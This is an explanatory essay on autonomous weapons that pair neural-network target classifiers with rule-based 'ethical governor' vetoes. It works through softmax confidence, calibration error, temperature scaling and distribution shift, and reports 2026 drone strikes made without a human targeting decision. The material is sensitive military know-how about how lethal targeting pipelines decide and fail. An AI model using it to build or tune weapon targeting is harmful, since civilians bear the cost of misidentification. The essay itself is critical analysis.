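# Overconfident neural perception and rule-based vetoes in lethal weapons

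## How a classifier and a rule checker are joined in a weapon

Once launched or switched on, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a further human decision. Its software must turn sensor data into a description of the scene (a lorry, a tank, a hospital roof) and determine whether the laws of war and the weapon's orders allow an attack there. Engineers have good but different tools for these two tasks, so some designs join two very different kinds of program.

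The description comes from a *classifier*, a trained neural network that assigns an input, such as an image, to one of a set of classes. Engineers show the network thousands of labelled pictures and adjust its internal numbers until its answers match the labels, rather than writing down what a tank looks like. The trained network handles odd angles, dust and half-hidden vehicles far better than hand-written descriptions did, but nobody can inspect it and find its definition of a tank.

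The weapon may not carry out a lethal action until an older kind of program has checked it against a list of logical rules and approved it. Weapons researchers call this program a *governor* and its refusal a *veto*. The best-known design is the "ethical governor" that the roboticist Ronald Arkin and his Georgia Tech colleagues Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan described in 2009. They took the word "governor" from the device that James Watt put on the steam engine to keep the engine within safe bounds.

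One rule from that design shows why rules are appealing. It has a type (prohibition), an origin (the laws of war), a short title, a plain English text on the protection of cultural property, a flag that switches it on or off, and a logical form: the target has been discriminated AND the target is near a cultural landmark. "Discriminated" is the military term for distinguished from things a soldier may not attack. A lawyer can compare the rule with the treaty, and an auditor can list every rule in force on a given mission. When the governor blocks an attack, it passes the name of the rule that caused the block to the planning software and warns the operator. Changing the rules that encode the laws of war requires a special two-key permission. The millions of numbers inside a neural network can't be checked or controlled in these ways.

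There was some public demand for this too. Arkin's final report to the US Army Research Office, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), summarised an online survey of soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and the general public. It found that 72% agreed that standards such as the laws of war and the rules of engagement apply to robots, and 66% wanted a robot to meet higher standards than a soldier. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology, so the results don't represent world opinion. The laws of war were the most concrete of the standards offered and drew the most agreement.

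The rule about cultural landmarks doesn't specify how to tell a cemetery from a car park. A person or a system has to determine whether "near a cultural landmark" is true in a given situation, and in the hybrid design the neural network supplies much of that information.

### One attack, from image to verdict

Take a drone above a road, with a single vehicle in its camera frame. Its classifier has three classes: military truck, ambulance, civilian lorry. (A real one would have more, which changes nothing in the argument.) The network passes the pixel values through its layers and puts out one raw number per class, which engineers call a logit. Say the logits are 4.0 for military truck, 1.0 for ambulance and 0.5 for civilian lorry. They have no unit and no fixed range. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

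pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the logit for class i, n is the number of classes and pᵢ is the share that class i receives. The exponentials of the three logits are about 54.6, 2.7 and 1.6, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.926, 0.046 and 0.028. The largest share is the *confidence score*, the number between 0 and 1 that the classifier attaches to its answer. In this case the classifier outputs "military truck" with a confidence score of 0.93.

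Softmax scores lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1, as probabilities do, but nothing in the formula makes them match how often the classifier is right. Softmax depends only on the differences between the logits, so adding ten to all three leaves the scores unchanged. Doubling them from 4, 1 and 0.5 to 8, 2 and 1 raises the score for military truck from 0.926 to 0.997, although the picture and the ranking of the classes stay the same. The usual way of training a classifier encourages this stretching. It minimises a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the correct class's score, which is 0.077 at a score of 0.926 and 0.003 at 0.997. The penalty therefore keeps falling as the logits grow, long after the answer is right. Temperature scaling adjusts the same scale by dividing the logits by one fitted number.

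The governor cannot use 0.93 because it works with *predicates*, statements that it treats as true or false, such as "the target is a military truck" or "a hospital is within the blast radius". Someone therefore has to pick a *threshold*, the score above which a predicate counts as true. With a threshold of 0.90, "the target is a military truck" becomes true, and the governor ignores the 0.046 that the network gave to ambulance. Other predicates come from the navigation system, which establishes that the vehicle is inside the zone where the mission allows attacks, and from a stored map, which shows no hospital nearby.

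The governor then checks the attack against its rules, which forbid attacks outside the zone, attacks that would damage a hospital, and attacks on ambulances. Based on the predicates supplied, the attack breaks none of them. The mission orders call for the destruction of military trucks, and the target is labeled a military truck, so the governor approves the attack.

If the vehicle was in fact an ambulance, the pixels are still the same, so the logits, score, predicates and verdict are too. The governor did not malfunction, and every step of its derivation is valid. The rule against attacking ambulances was active and correctly evaluated, but the predicate it relied on was wrongly set to false. Ten more rules about ambulances would not have changed the verdict if they all relied on the same label.

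### The interface in the Georgia Tech governor

The 2009 design connects the classifier to the rules at the same points. For each candidate target, the perception system outputs a pair (p, λ), where p is a class such as "combatant" or "noncombatant" and λ is a measure of certainty. Someone sets a threshold τ for each class before the mission begins. An evidence module combines the perceptual data with the robot's own state, the mission parameters and any outside intelligence to produce logical assertions: Target Within Killzone, Target Is Discriminated, Target Is a Muster (a gathering of soldiers). It posts these to a shared store called the evidence blackboard.

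Each time the weapon proposes a lethal action, the evidence module writes the assertions to the blackboard afresh. A second module, the constraint interpreter, fits these assertions into the rules and checks the rules in a fixed order. If any prohibition applies, the governor suppresses the attack. The governor also suppresses the attack if no rule of engagement requires it. If the attack passes both checks, a third routine searches the available weapons and release points for a combination that does acceptably little collateral damage. The blackboard is the interpreter's only source of facts about the scene, and it records the target's identity as a plain statement. In the example rule, the condition "the target has been discriminated" has no slot for a degree of certainty.

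The design does allow for uncertainty. A target whose λ stays below τ is not eligible for attack, and the designers suggest that the robot could then manoeuvre to get a better look. They also meant to update the identification with intelligence from the US military's information network, by methods "yet to be determined but likely probabilistic". They did not specify where λ comes from or how anyone would check that a λ of 0.9 is warranted. They call it "a major assumption of this research" that perception can tell targets apart accurately in the fog of war and attach uncertainty measures to its answers, though they believed this would ultimately hold. The design works with any perception software that outputs a class and a certainty, and today the obvious candidate is a neural network with its softmax score used as λ.

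The demonstrations ran in MissionLab, the laboratory's own simulator, with an imaginary unmanned aircraft carrying four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound bombs on a hunter-killer mission. In one scenario, the aircraft finds enemy soldiers at a funeral inside a zone where it may attack. The underlying controller proposes to fire, but the governor suppresses the attack because a cemetery counts as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a crowded apartment block and a parked taxi. The governor tests bomb release points until it finds one that spares both buildings, and treats the possible deaths of the people in the taxi as acceptable. Both scenarios assume that the aircraft has correctly identified the soldiers, the convoy and the taxi before the governor acts.

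So the scenarios are evidence that the rules work as intended when the facts are right. None of them includes a wrong fact, but the first is easy to adapt. If the people at the funeral were a family whom the classifier had mistaken for soldiers, the landmark rule would still block the attack because they were in a cemetery. The hybrid's real merit here is that a rule drawing on a second source, such as a map, can stop an attack based on a mistake in the first. But if the same family were having a picnic in an open field inside the zone, and the weapon had orders to attack any muster, there would be no second source to block the attack, and it would go ahead because of the classifier's mistake.

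The system existed only in simulation. Arkin's report to the Army describes a prototype within the laboratory's mission software, with videos of the test scenarios, and does not mention a physical weapon.

### What a confidence score ought to mean

If an approval can hang on 0.93 being above 0.90, it matters a good deal whether 0.93 is an honest number. The standard of honesty is *calibration*, the agreement between scores and results. A classifier is calibrated if, of all the answers it gives at 0.9, about 90% are right, and likewise at every other score:

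P(the answer is right | the score is c) = c, for every c

People apply the same test to weather forecasters. One day's weather can't show whether a forecast of a 70% chance of rain was correct, but over a few hundred such forecasts it should rain about 70% of the time. Calibration describes a large set of answers, so the term doesn't apply to a single detection.

To check it, an engineer takes a set of labelled test images, runs the classifier on them and sorts the answers into groups, usually called bins, with similar scores. For each bin the engineer works out the average confidence and the accuracy, meaning the fraction of answers that were right. A plot of accuracy against confidence is a *reliability diagram*. A calibrated classifier gives points along the diagonal, and points below the diagonal mean overconfidence, with fewer right answers than the scores promised. The *expected calibration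 error* (ECE) boils the diagram down to one number, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in which each bin counts according to its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

The sum runs over the bins, nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers.

In a hypothetical test with 1,000 detections, the classifier gives 600 of them a score of 0.95, and 480 of those are right. Its accuracy on that group is 0.80, so the gap between score and accuracy is 0.15. It gives the other 400 a score of 0.70, and 280 are right, so there is no gap. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its group's share of the detections, which gives 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.09.

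The ECE of nine points combines the error rate among detections that pass the threshold, which is what matters for a veto, with the error rate among those that don't. With the threshold at 0.90, as before, only the 600 overconfident detections reach the rules as true predicates. At a confidence of 0.95, 30 of them should have been wrong, but 120 were. The other 400 are well calibrated and lower the ECE, but the rules never use them as premises.

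The measured calibration error also depends on how the engineer chooses the bins. Suppose one bin covers all scores from 0.90 to 1.00 and holds 300 answers at 0.91, all correct, and 300 at 0.99, of which 246 are correct. The first group is underconfident by 0.09 and the second is overconfident by 0.17. Together they have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.91, a gap of only 0.04. Putting each group in its own bin would give an average gap of 0.13. The single bin gives a lower figure because the underconfident answers partly cancel out the overconfident ones, which are the dangerous ones here.

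Even a perfectly calibrated classifier can be useless. Suppose the *base rate* of military vehicles on a road is 92%, meaning that 92 of every 100 vehicles belong to the enemy army. A classifier that ignores the camera and answers "military, 0.92" to every picture will be right 92% of the time. Its reliability diagram is a single point on the diagonal and its ECE is zero, but it cannot tell one vehicle from another. If the threshold is 0.90, every vehicle passes, and the governor receives "the target is military" for all 100 vehicles, including the eight that are not. Statisticians therefore treat calibration and *resolution* as separate properties. Resolution is the extent to which the scores differ between cases that turn out differently, and this classifier has none.

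A real classifier can fail in the same way on a small part of its work. Suppose it answers "military truck" 1,000 times at 0.95 confidence and is right 950 times, so its ECE is zero. If 20 of the 50 mistakes were ambulances, and no other ambulances passed the camera, its accuracy on ambulances is also zero. The 0.95 is an average over everything in the test and doesn't measure accuracy on the group that the rules exist to protect. It also holds only for that mix of vehicles, and the mix in front of a weapon may be quite different.

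### Weapons in use in 2026

Armies already use the perception half of this pipeline. CSIS, a Washington research institute, reports in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* that target-recognition software on drones has extended its range from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two in ideal conditions. It says the software can pick out decoys and camouflage that fool the human eye, but that the models need a constant supply of fresh battlefield data to stay accurate. For most of the war in Ukraine, such software took over only in the last seconds of an attack, after an operator had chosen the target.

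On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. The New York Times reported in August that no human had made the final targeting decision. *NYT* (2026), from the independent Russian news site Meduza, summarises the investigation in full. The drones were Molniyas, a cheap fixed-wing type, and had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The fatal drone belonged to a group of about six that gave off no radio signals. Inside the drones, investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin minicomputers, which cost a few hundred dollars. Because the computer was not encrypted, Ukrainian experts could view the terrain images that kept the drone on course, as well as code that they said showed the kinds of target it had been trained to recognise and attack.

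As the investigators understand it, an operator programs the drone to fly to a place like a petrol station, and on the approach the onboard software locks onto an object of a class it has learned, such as a propane tank. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, this drone failed to clear an apartment building on the way, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

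Nearly all of this comes from one side in the war. Times reporters saw and photographed the computers in two recovered drones, and Nvidia confirmed what the modules were. But, as Meduza points out, the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the Times article, and nobody has published the code. Other evidence makes autonomy plausible. Five days before the strike, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported a Molniya with no control antenna. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* quotes him saying it had "only a camera and a computer". It is less clear how common such drones are. 24 Kanal's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ* reports him saying that Russia was using them in large numbers in Zaporizhzhia, while Digi24 reports him saying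 that both sides were in the first stages of testing autonomous target selection in combat.

Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these deaths were the first that Russia inflicted with no human in the loop. Ukraine may have killed soldiers this way earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) relays a drone maker's account of a test two years before, near Bakhmut, in which ten quadcopters flew towards the front with instructions to destroy everything they met, and two Russian soldiers died.

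On the published account, the drone in the Zaporizhzhia deaths hit a wall on the way to an object it may well have identified correctly, so the deaths are not a case of a confident wrong label. If the Ukrainian reading of the code is right, the weapon carried a classifier and a list of classes to attack, and a match between the two was enough to send it in. A list of object classes contains no law to interpret, so the analysts in Semafor's report may overestimate the software when they worry that it leaves machines to interpret the laws of war. Nothing in the list establishes whether a propane tank at a petrol station is a military objective or who is standing next to it. A governor's rules are meant to address those questions, which even a perfect classifier would not have answered.

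The city's defences now include plastic sheeting propped at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse the image recognition, Tom's Hardware reports. This targets the system's weak point, the first step of the chain, before any score exists.

No fielded weapon is publicly known to carry a governor like Georgia Tech's, which checks each proposed attack against rules drawn from the laws of war. Published descriptions of the recovered Molniya computers mention terrain images and target classes but no rule checker. That does not prove there was none, and armies do not publish their targeting software. Some weapons have simpler limits, such as a boundary outside which they will not strike. The public evidence for a full hybrid of classifier and rule checker still consists of prototypes and simulations.

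## Correcting confidence scores, and what happens when conditions change

The drone in the worked example had a confidence score of 0.93, against a threshold of 0.90. If its scores run ten points too high, as image classifiers' scores often do, the governor should never have received that label as a fact. Engineers know a good deal about why scores run high and have easy ways to lower them. These corrections work well on images like the ones used to fit them, but they help much less on other images and sometimes make the scores less accurate.

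### Why training drives scores up

Engineers call the penalty that training minimises, minus the logarithm of the correct class's score, the log-loss. For each labelled picture, the training program adjusts the network's internal numbers slightly in the direction that lowers it. The push on the correct class's logit has a simple size:

push = 1 − p

Here p is the correct class's current score. The push is 0.5 at a score of 0.5, 0.074 at 0.926, and 0.003 at 0.997. It never reaches zero, because softmax gives a score of exactly 1 only when the logits are infinitely far apart. So pictures that the network already classifies correctly keep pushing its logits further apart for as long as training lasts.

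This would do no harm if the network still got a realistic share of its training pictures wrong, because the log-loss penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a network with two classes is right on 90 of every 100 new pictures and gives every answer the same score. At a score of 0.90, its average penalty is 0.9 × 0.105 + 0.1 × 2.303, or 0.325. At 0.99, it is 0.9 × 0.010 + 0.1 × 4.605, or 0.470. So on new pictures, the score that matches the network's accuracy has the lower penalty.

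A large network can nearly memorize its training pictures. Once it classifies them all correctly, there are no mistakes left to hold its confidence scores down, and the training penalty is lowest when every score is 1. The scores then reflect the network's accuracy on its training pictures rather than on new ones.

Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, tracked calibration while training ResNet-50, a widely used image network, on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. The expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was lowest after about 60 passes through the data. By pass 200 it had risen, while accuracy had improved only a little. They also split the pictures by their confidence scores at pass 60. By the end of training, the scores of the hard pictures, which had been low at pass 60, had almost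 caught up with those of the easy ones. ECE also reached its minimum early in a newer kind of image network and in a language model that they adapted to multiple-choice questions.

The preprint proposes freezing a copy of the network when it is best calibrated, then penalising the final network if its scores drift too far from the copy's. This method beat existing ones in the preprint's own comparisons, but the work is new and independent groups have not yet assessed it.

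Overconfidence became a standard concern in the field after Chuan Guo and colleagues published *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* in 2017. According to *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025), Guo's group found that the networks of the time, including ResNet, systematically assigned too much confidence to wrong answers, and many later studies agreed.

### Dividing the logits by one number

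The correction that Guo and colleagues are best known for is temperature scaling. It leaves the trained network alone and divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before softmax turns the logits into scores:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / (exp(z₁ / T) + exp(z₂ / T) + … + exp(zₙ / T))

A temperature T above 1 shrinks the differences between logits and pulls the scores closer together. A temperature below 1 does the reverse. To choose T, an engineer finds the value that gives the lowest average log-loss on labelled pictures held out from training. Because these pictures are new to the network, it makes a realistic share of mistakes on them, whereas it makes too few on its training pictures.

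In the earlier example, the drone's logits were 4.0 for military truck, 1.0 for ambulance and 0.5 for civilian lorry. In a simplified case, the engineer has a hundred held-out pictures that all produce these logits, and 80 show military trucks, ten show ambulances and ten show civilian lorries. The score for "military truck" should then be 0.80.

| Temperature | Military truck | Ambulance | Civilian lorry | Average penalty |
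|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no correction) | 0.926 | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.727 |
| 1.56 | 0.799 | 0.117 | 0.085 | 0.642 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.160 | 0.124 | 0.659 |

The penalty is lowest at a temperature of about 1.56, which lowers the score for military truck to 0.80. This is below the 0.90 threshold, so the predicate "the target is a military truck" is no longer set to true, and the governor blocks the attack. The other two scores are close to their true value of 0.10 but don't match it exactly, because a single temperature can't fit all three scores.

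Temperature scaling has limits that matter for a veto. It never changes which class scores highest, so an ambulance labelled as a military truck keeps that label and only its score changes. With two classes, it doesn't change how the pictures rank by score either. Setting T to 2 and keeping the threshold at 0.90 lets through exactly the same detections as a threshold of 0.988 on the uncorrected scores. Here, scaling is a principled way to choose a stricter threshold, and the network tells trucks from ambulances no better than before. With three or more classes, the ranking can change somewhat.

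However large T is, the top score never falls below one divided by the number of classes, which is 0.5 with two classes.

### Averaging several networks

A *deep ensemble*, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, is a set of networks that engineers train separately on the same task from different random starting points. Each one scores the picture, and the ensemble's score is the plain average:

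p = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_M) / M

M is the number of networks, often five. If five networks score a vehicle as a military truck at 0.97, 0.95, 0.92, 0.60 and 0.55, the average is about 0.80. The ensemble falls below the threshold, although three of the five networks would have cleared it alone.

The method averages the confidence scores of five networks trained on the same pictures. The networks tend to agree on the kinds of picture that were common in training and disagree on the kinds that were rare, so the average falls where it should. The method does not help when all five make the same mistake, which is quite likely if none of their training pictures showed an ambulance from above. It also takes five times as much computing as a single network, a real drawback for an expendable drone with a small onboard computer.

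Researchers disagree about how much ensembles improve calibration. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier studies in which ensembles produced better-calibrated scores and others in which they did no better than their individual members. There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, because the average of several calibrated networks' scores is not necessarily calibrated.

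### Newer networks on familiar pictures

Some of the best recent image networks are underconfident instead of overconfident. Hekler and colleagues compared three older designs with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) on ImageNet, a collection of web photographs in a thousand classes. They fitted the corrections on a tenth of its validation pictures and tested on the rest.

The newer networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, because their scores were too low. ConvNeXt was right on 86.2% of the pictures and had an ECE of 0.094, which puts its average score at roughly 0.77. The Vision Transformer, an older design, was right on 81.8% and had an ECE of 0.038. Temperature scaling, which adjusts the scores with a single fitted number, cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and the Vision Transformer's to 0.021, so it corrects most of the calibration error on familiar pictures. The claim that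 neural networks are simply overconfident is out of date.

Underconfidence is the safer error for a weapon because it makes the weapon hold fire more often than the classifier's accuracy warrants. Hekler and colleagues make a similar point about medicine. But the ECE penalizes underconfidence and overconfidence equally, and the correction for underconfidence is a temperature below 1, which raises scores. With two classes and a temperature of 0.7, a detection at 0.85 rises to 0.92 and clears a threshold of 0.90. The ECE improves, and the governor approves more attacks. Those extra approvals are justified only if the images the weapon processes in use resemble those used to fit the temperature.

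### Why a correction need not hold elsewhere

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data a network was trained or corrected on and the data it receives in use. It can make a well-calibrated confidence score unreliable in at least two ways.

Confidence scores can become wrong when the mix of objects changes, even if each object looks the same as before. Suppose an engineer corrects a classifier's scores on a test range with 200 military trucks and 200 ambulances. The classifier labels 90 of the trucks and ten of the ambulances "military truck" with a score of 0.90. Of those 100 labels, 90 are right, so the score is accurate. Now the weapon flies over an evacuation route with 20 trucks and 180 ambulances. The classifier treats each kind of vehicle as before, so 45% of the trucks and 5% of the ambulances get that label and score. That is nine of each, so only half of the labels are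 now right. The temperature the engineer set on the test range is wrong for this route.

Cloud, dust, a new camera or a different angle can also change the pictures. The ideal temperature may be 1.5 for clear pictures and 5 for hazy ones, but the formula has no input that distinguishes them, so it divides by 1.5 in both cases.

Hekler and colleagues tested this with 95 altered copies of ImageNet, made by applying 19 kinds of corruption, such as fog, frost and blur, at five levels of severity. The older networks became more overconfident as the images got worse. In the newer ones the ECE went down, because their confidence scores had started out too low and accuracy fell toward them. ConvNeXt stayed underconfident even under severe corruption.

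The corrected versions did less well. At the two highest severities, EVA's ECE was worse with temperature scaling than without it, by 0.018 and 0.034. This is probably because a correction for underconfidence keeps raising scores after the underconfidence has gone. For example, a network might be right 86% of the time with an average score of 0.77, so the fitted temperature raises the average to 0.86. If heavy fog lowers its accuracy to 55% and its raw average score to 0.56, the raw scores happen to need almost no correction. The same temperature would still raise the average to about 0.66, leaving the network overconfident by 11 points.

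The same happened on real photographs. ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 pictures chosen because an older network got them wrong. On these pictures, the corrections that had worked so well for ConvNeXt made its confidence scores less accurate than with no correction.

The good results from newer networks may not carry over to weapons, because they did not hold up in a test on medical images. Hekler and colleagues adapted their networks to breast ultrasound, chest X-rays, skin photographs and retinal scans, where labelled data are scarcer and there are few classes. When they corrupted the skin photographs, the older pattern returned, and the more mistakes a network made, the larger its ECE, in new and old designs alike. They conclude that the robustness on ImageNet came from training on vast amounts of similar pictures, not from the design of the network. Military target pictures are more like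 the medical collections than like web photographs, since there are few of them and the differences that matter are often small.

The problem also occurs outside image recognition. In *When Active Learning Fails, Uncalibrated Out of Distribution Uncertainty Quantification Might Be the Problem*, Dale, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict properties of materials, leaving out every compound that contained a chosen element. When they left out fluorine, the average error in predicted formation energy was 0.036 on familiar compounds and 1.091 on compounds with fluorine. When they left out iron, the error rose only from 0.037 to 0.064, so some unfamiliar data cause far less trouble than others, and it isn't obvious beforehand which. Correcting the models' uncertainty estimates on familiar compounds made those estimates worse at describing the errors on unfamiliar ones.

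### The Air Force's missile detector

Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports a widely quoted military test. Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described it in a talk. An experimental target-recognition program had done well on data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. When the testers gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", Simpson said.

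He found the confidence scores more worrying than the accuracy: "It was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time." He blamed the training data rather than the algorithm.

At face value, that is a gap of 65 points between confidence and accuracy. Of every 100 detections scored 0.90, ten should have been wrong, but 75 were. A governor with a threshold of 0.90 would have received all 100 as true predicates. A temperature fitted on the slanted views could hardly have helped, because fitting on those pictures would not have produced a correction that large. If the program was only choosing between "missile" and "no missile", no temperature could have lowered its scores to match its 25% accuracy, because the higher of two scores cannot go below 0.5.

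But the public record of this test consists of a few sentences from one general. Simpson did not say how many images were used, what type of network it was or what counted as a right answer, and the Air Force does not appear to have released a report or any data. The 90% could be an average confidence score, or it could mean that the program reported high confidence in nine cases out of ten.

Later mentions of the case add no new information. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Ukraine defense*, a news digest of 13 December 2021, only referred readers to the Defense One story. Air Force Times retold it in 2026 as a result "in real conditions", but Simpson had described a test in which the sensor and the angle changed. The case illustrates the problem well but is weak evidence of how common it is.

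The same Air Force Times article cites Pentagon figures, first published by Bloomberg in 2024, for Maven, the US military's targeting platform. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility. The figures don't show whether Maven's confidence scores fell along with its accuracy, which is information a governor would need.

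Simpson's diagnosis fits what is known about military data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, told Defense One that programs become brittle when too much of their training data comes from one vantage point. Makers of driverless cars can photograph more pedestrians, but the Air Force can't easily collect pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle, so developers increasingly use artificial images made from the real ones they have.

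### Overhead pictures under cloud, noise and blur

The closest measurements in the open literature of what Simpson described come from civilian research. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 *encoders*, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers that a small classifier can use. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images and seven from everyday photographs, and one was a simple baseline with random filters. They kept every encoder frozen and trained the same kind of small classifier on top of each, using four collections of overhead images with 10 to 45 classes.

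They then damaged the test pictures in three ways, at five severities each. Artificial clouds with shadows covered from about 20% to all of the picture. Sensor noise imitated a failing or poorly lit detector, and motion blur imitated a moving platform. They fitted each temperature on 400 clean pictures and no damaged ones, as an engineer must when finishing the software before anyone knows the weather over the target.

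The encoders did well on clean images, and their confidence scores were close to their accuracy. The table gives the average accuracy of all 16 encoders and the average ECE of the two main groups, before any correction.

| Condition | Accuracy | ECE, trained on overhead images | ECE, trained on everyday photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.84 | 0.034 | 0.038 |
| Cloud, severity 3 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
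| Cloud, severity 5 | 0.15 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Sensor noise, severity 3 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.43 |
| Sensor noise, severity 5 | 0.08 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Motion blur, severity 3 | 0.66 | 0.17 | 0.07 |
| Motion blur, severity 5 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.19 |

No one can classify ground under complete cloud, so the drop in accuracy to 0.15 is expected, but the confidence scores should have dropped with it. Since nearly all the error was overconfidence, adding the average ECE to the average accuracy gives a rough average score of about 0.69 at cloud severity 3 and 0.65 at severity 5. Between clean skies and total cloud, accuracy fell by almost 70 percentage points and the scores by about 20.

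On average, temperature scaling made practically no difference. At cloud severity 3, the average ECE of the encoders trained on overhead images went from 0.400 to 0.403, and that of the encoders trained on everyday photographs went from 0.241 to 0.251. Some encoders changed more, in both directions. Scaling lowered Prithvi's ECE by 0.066 and raised Swin-Tiny's by 0.069. Swin-Tiny had been the best calibrated under cloud, with an ECE of 0.09.

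Ensembles of five classifiers on the same frozen encoder did somewhat better. At the highest cloud severity, they reduced the ECE of one encoder, OLMo-Base, by 0.18, but it had started at 0.62. Prithvi's ECE fell slightly at moderate severity but rose above its uncorrected level at the highest. Because the five classifiers shared an encoder, this is a weaker test than using five networks trained separately from scratch.

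The most interesting attempt replaced the small classifier with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that keeps a range of functions consistent with the training data instead of choosing one. Where those functions differ, the confidence scores are lower. This roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud at about the same accuracy. But it tripled the ECE on clean pictures, from 0.036 to 0.108, and needed a lot of hand-tuning to give stable results. It may still be worthwhile for a weapon if the extra error on clean pictures comes from scores that are too low rather than too high.

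Lehmann and colleagues also let the classifier abstain when its score was low. They discarded the 10% of pictures with the lowest scores and measured accuracy on the rest. This helps on clean data, because mistakes tend to have low scores. The gain shrank to nothing as the cloud thickened, and it turned slightly negative for a few encoders under sensor noise. At the highest cloud severity, where 15% of all answers were right, low scores barely distinguished wrong answers from right ones.

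For 9.9% of test pictures across the three kinds of damage, the damage changed the encoder's internal numbers more than it did for the typical picture, and the classifier gave a wrong answer with a score above 0.9. A governor with a threshold of 0.90 would accept all of these wrong labels. The total share of confident mistakes is at least 9.9%, because this count leaves out pictures whose internal numbers changed less.

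Encoders trained on overhead images were more overconfident about overhead images than the other group, with a larger ECE in all 15 combinations of damage and severity. The researchers' best guess is that these encoders had learned to ignore disturbances. Their internal numbers changed less when cloud or noise covered the picture, so the classifier on top received much the same input and gave much the same score, even though the information needed for a right answer was gone. The evidence for this is correlational, and Panopticon doesn't fit the pattern, since its numbers also changed little but it was the least overconfident encoder of all. The groups also differ in size and design, which could also explain the difference in overconfidence.

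Testing on clean pictures wouldn't have shown a buyer any of this. The researchers ranked the 16 encoders by ECE on clean pictures and again at cloud severity 3. The agreement between the two rankings was 0.07, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. None of the 152 papers they reviewed on models of this kind reported a calibration measure. Where the word "calibration" appeared in those papers, it referred to adjusting the satellite's sensor.

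The damage in these experiments was artificial, and the classes were kinds of land and scene, not vehicles. Cloud also affects a low-flying drone's camera differently from a satellite's. The exact figures therefore shouldn't be applied to a weapon, but the order of events probably does carry over. Accuracy collapses first, and the confidence scores fall later and not far enough to match.

### What has helped

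Roschewitz and colleagues ran the broadest search for a better method, training 420 models and testing them on real shifts instead of artificial ones. Their eight tasks included mammograms from a different scanner, tissue slides with a different staining method, chest X-rays from other hospitals, wildlife photographs from new places, and drawings in place of photographs. They compared five ways of training with ten corrections applied afterwards, and never used the shifted images to choose settings.

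Starting from a *foundation model*, a large network already trained on an enormous general collection of images, made the most consistent difference. Models adapted from a foundation model were better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers applied. Further tests indicated that the benefit came from the earlier training, not the network's size.

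For a single network, a simple change to temperature scaling worked best. The researchers fitted the correction to ordinary pictures mixed with photographs of textures unrelated to any of the tasks, about one for every ten ordinary pictures. This did at least as well as a recent method designed specifically for shifted data, and it helped even with medical images, which look nothing like the textures. The likely reason is that a texture photograph belongs to none of the classes, so a high score on it is always a mistake, and the fitted temperature rises to allow for that.

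*Label smoothing* also limits how far training pushes the network's scores up. It replaces the target score of 1 for the correct class with something slightly lower. With the setting used in the study and three classes, the target is 0.967 for the correct class and 0.017 for each of the others. The push on the correct logit then becomes 0.967 − p, which reaches zero when p is 0.967. Combined with a second term that rewards spreading the scores out, label smoothing gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks when no later correction was applied. On two of them, it halved the ECE of ordinary training. With a later correction, no training method was consistently better than another.

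Ensembles of three networks beat single networks under shift, whichever correction was used. This supports the optimists in the older dispute. The best results overall came from adapting foundation models and scaling each network's temperature separately before averaging their scores. Adding texture photographs to this method often made results worse, perhaps because averaging and the textures each lower the scores and together lower them too far.

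These gains are real, but improving calibration on shifted pictures often made it worse on familiar ones, as it did for the Gaussian process under cloud. A designer therefore has to decide how much calibration to give up in clear conditions to improve it in bad ones, without knowing how often the weapon will meet each.

It is also unclear whether the gains extend to overhead images. Roschewitz and colleagues let the foundation models adapt to each task, while Lehmann and colleagues kept their encoders frozen, as most people do when using such models on satellite images. Full adaptation might have given better-calibrated scores under cloud. Lehmann and colleagues doubt it because in EarthShift, a separate benchmark of overhead images, the method of adaptation hardly changed how much accuracy models lost in new places and with new sensors. But EarthShift did not measure confidence, and they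 leave the question open.

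## Objects the network was never trained to recognise
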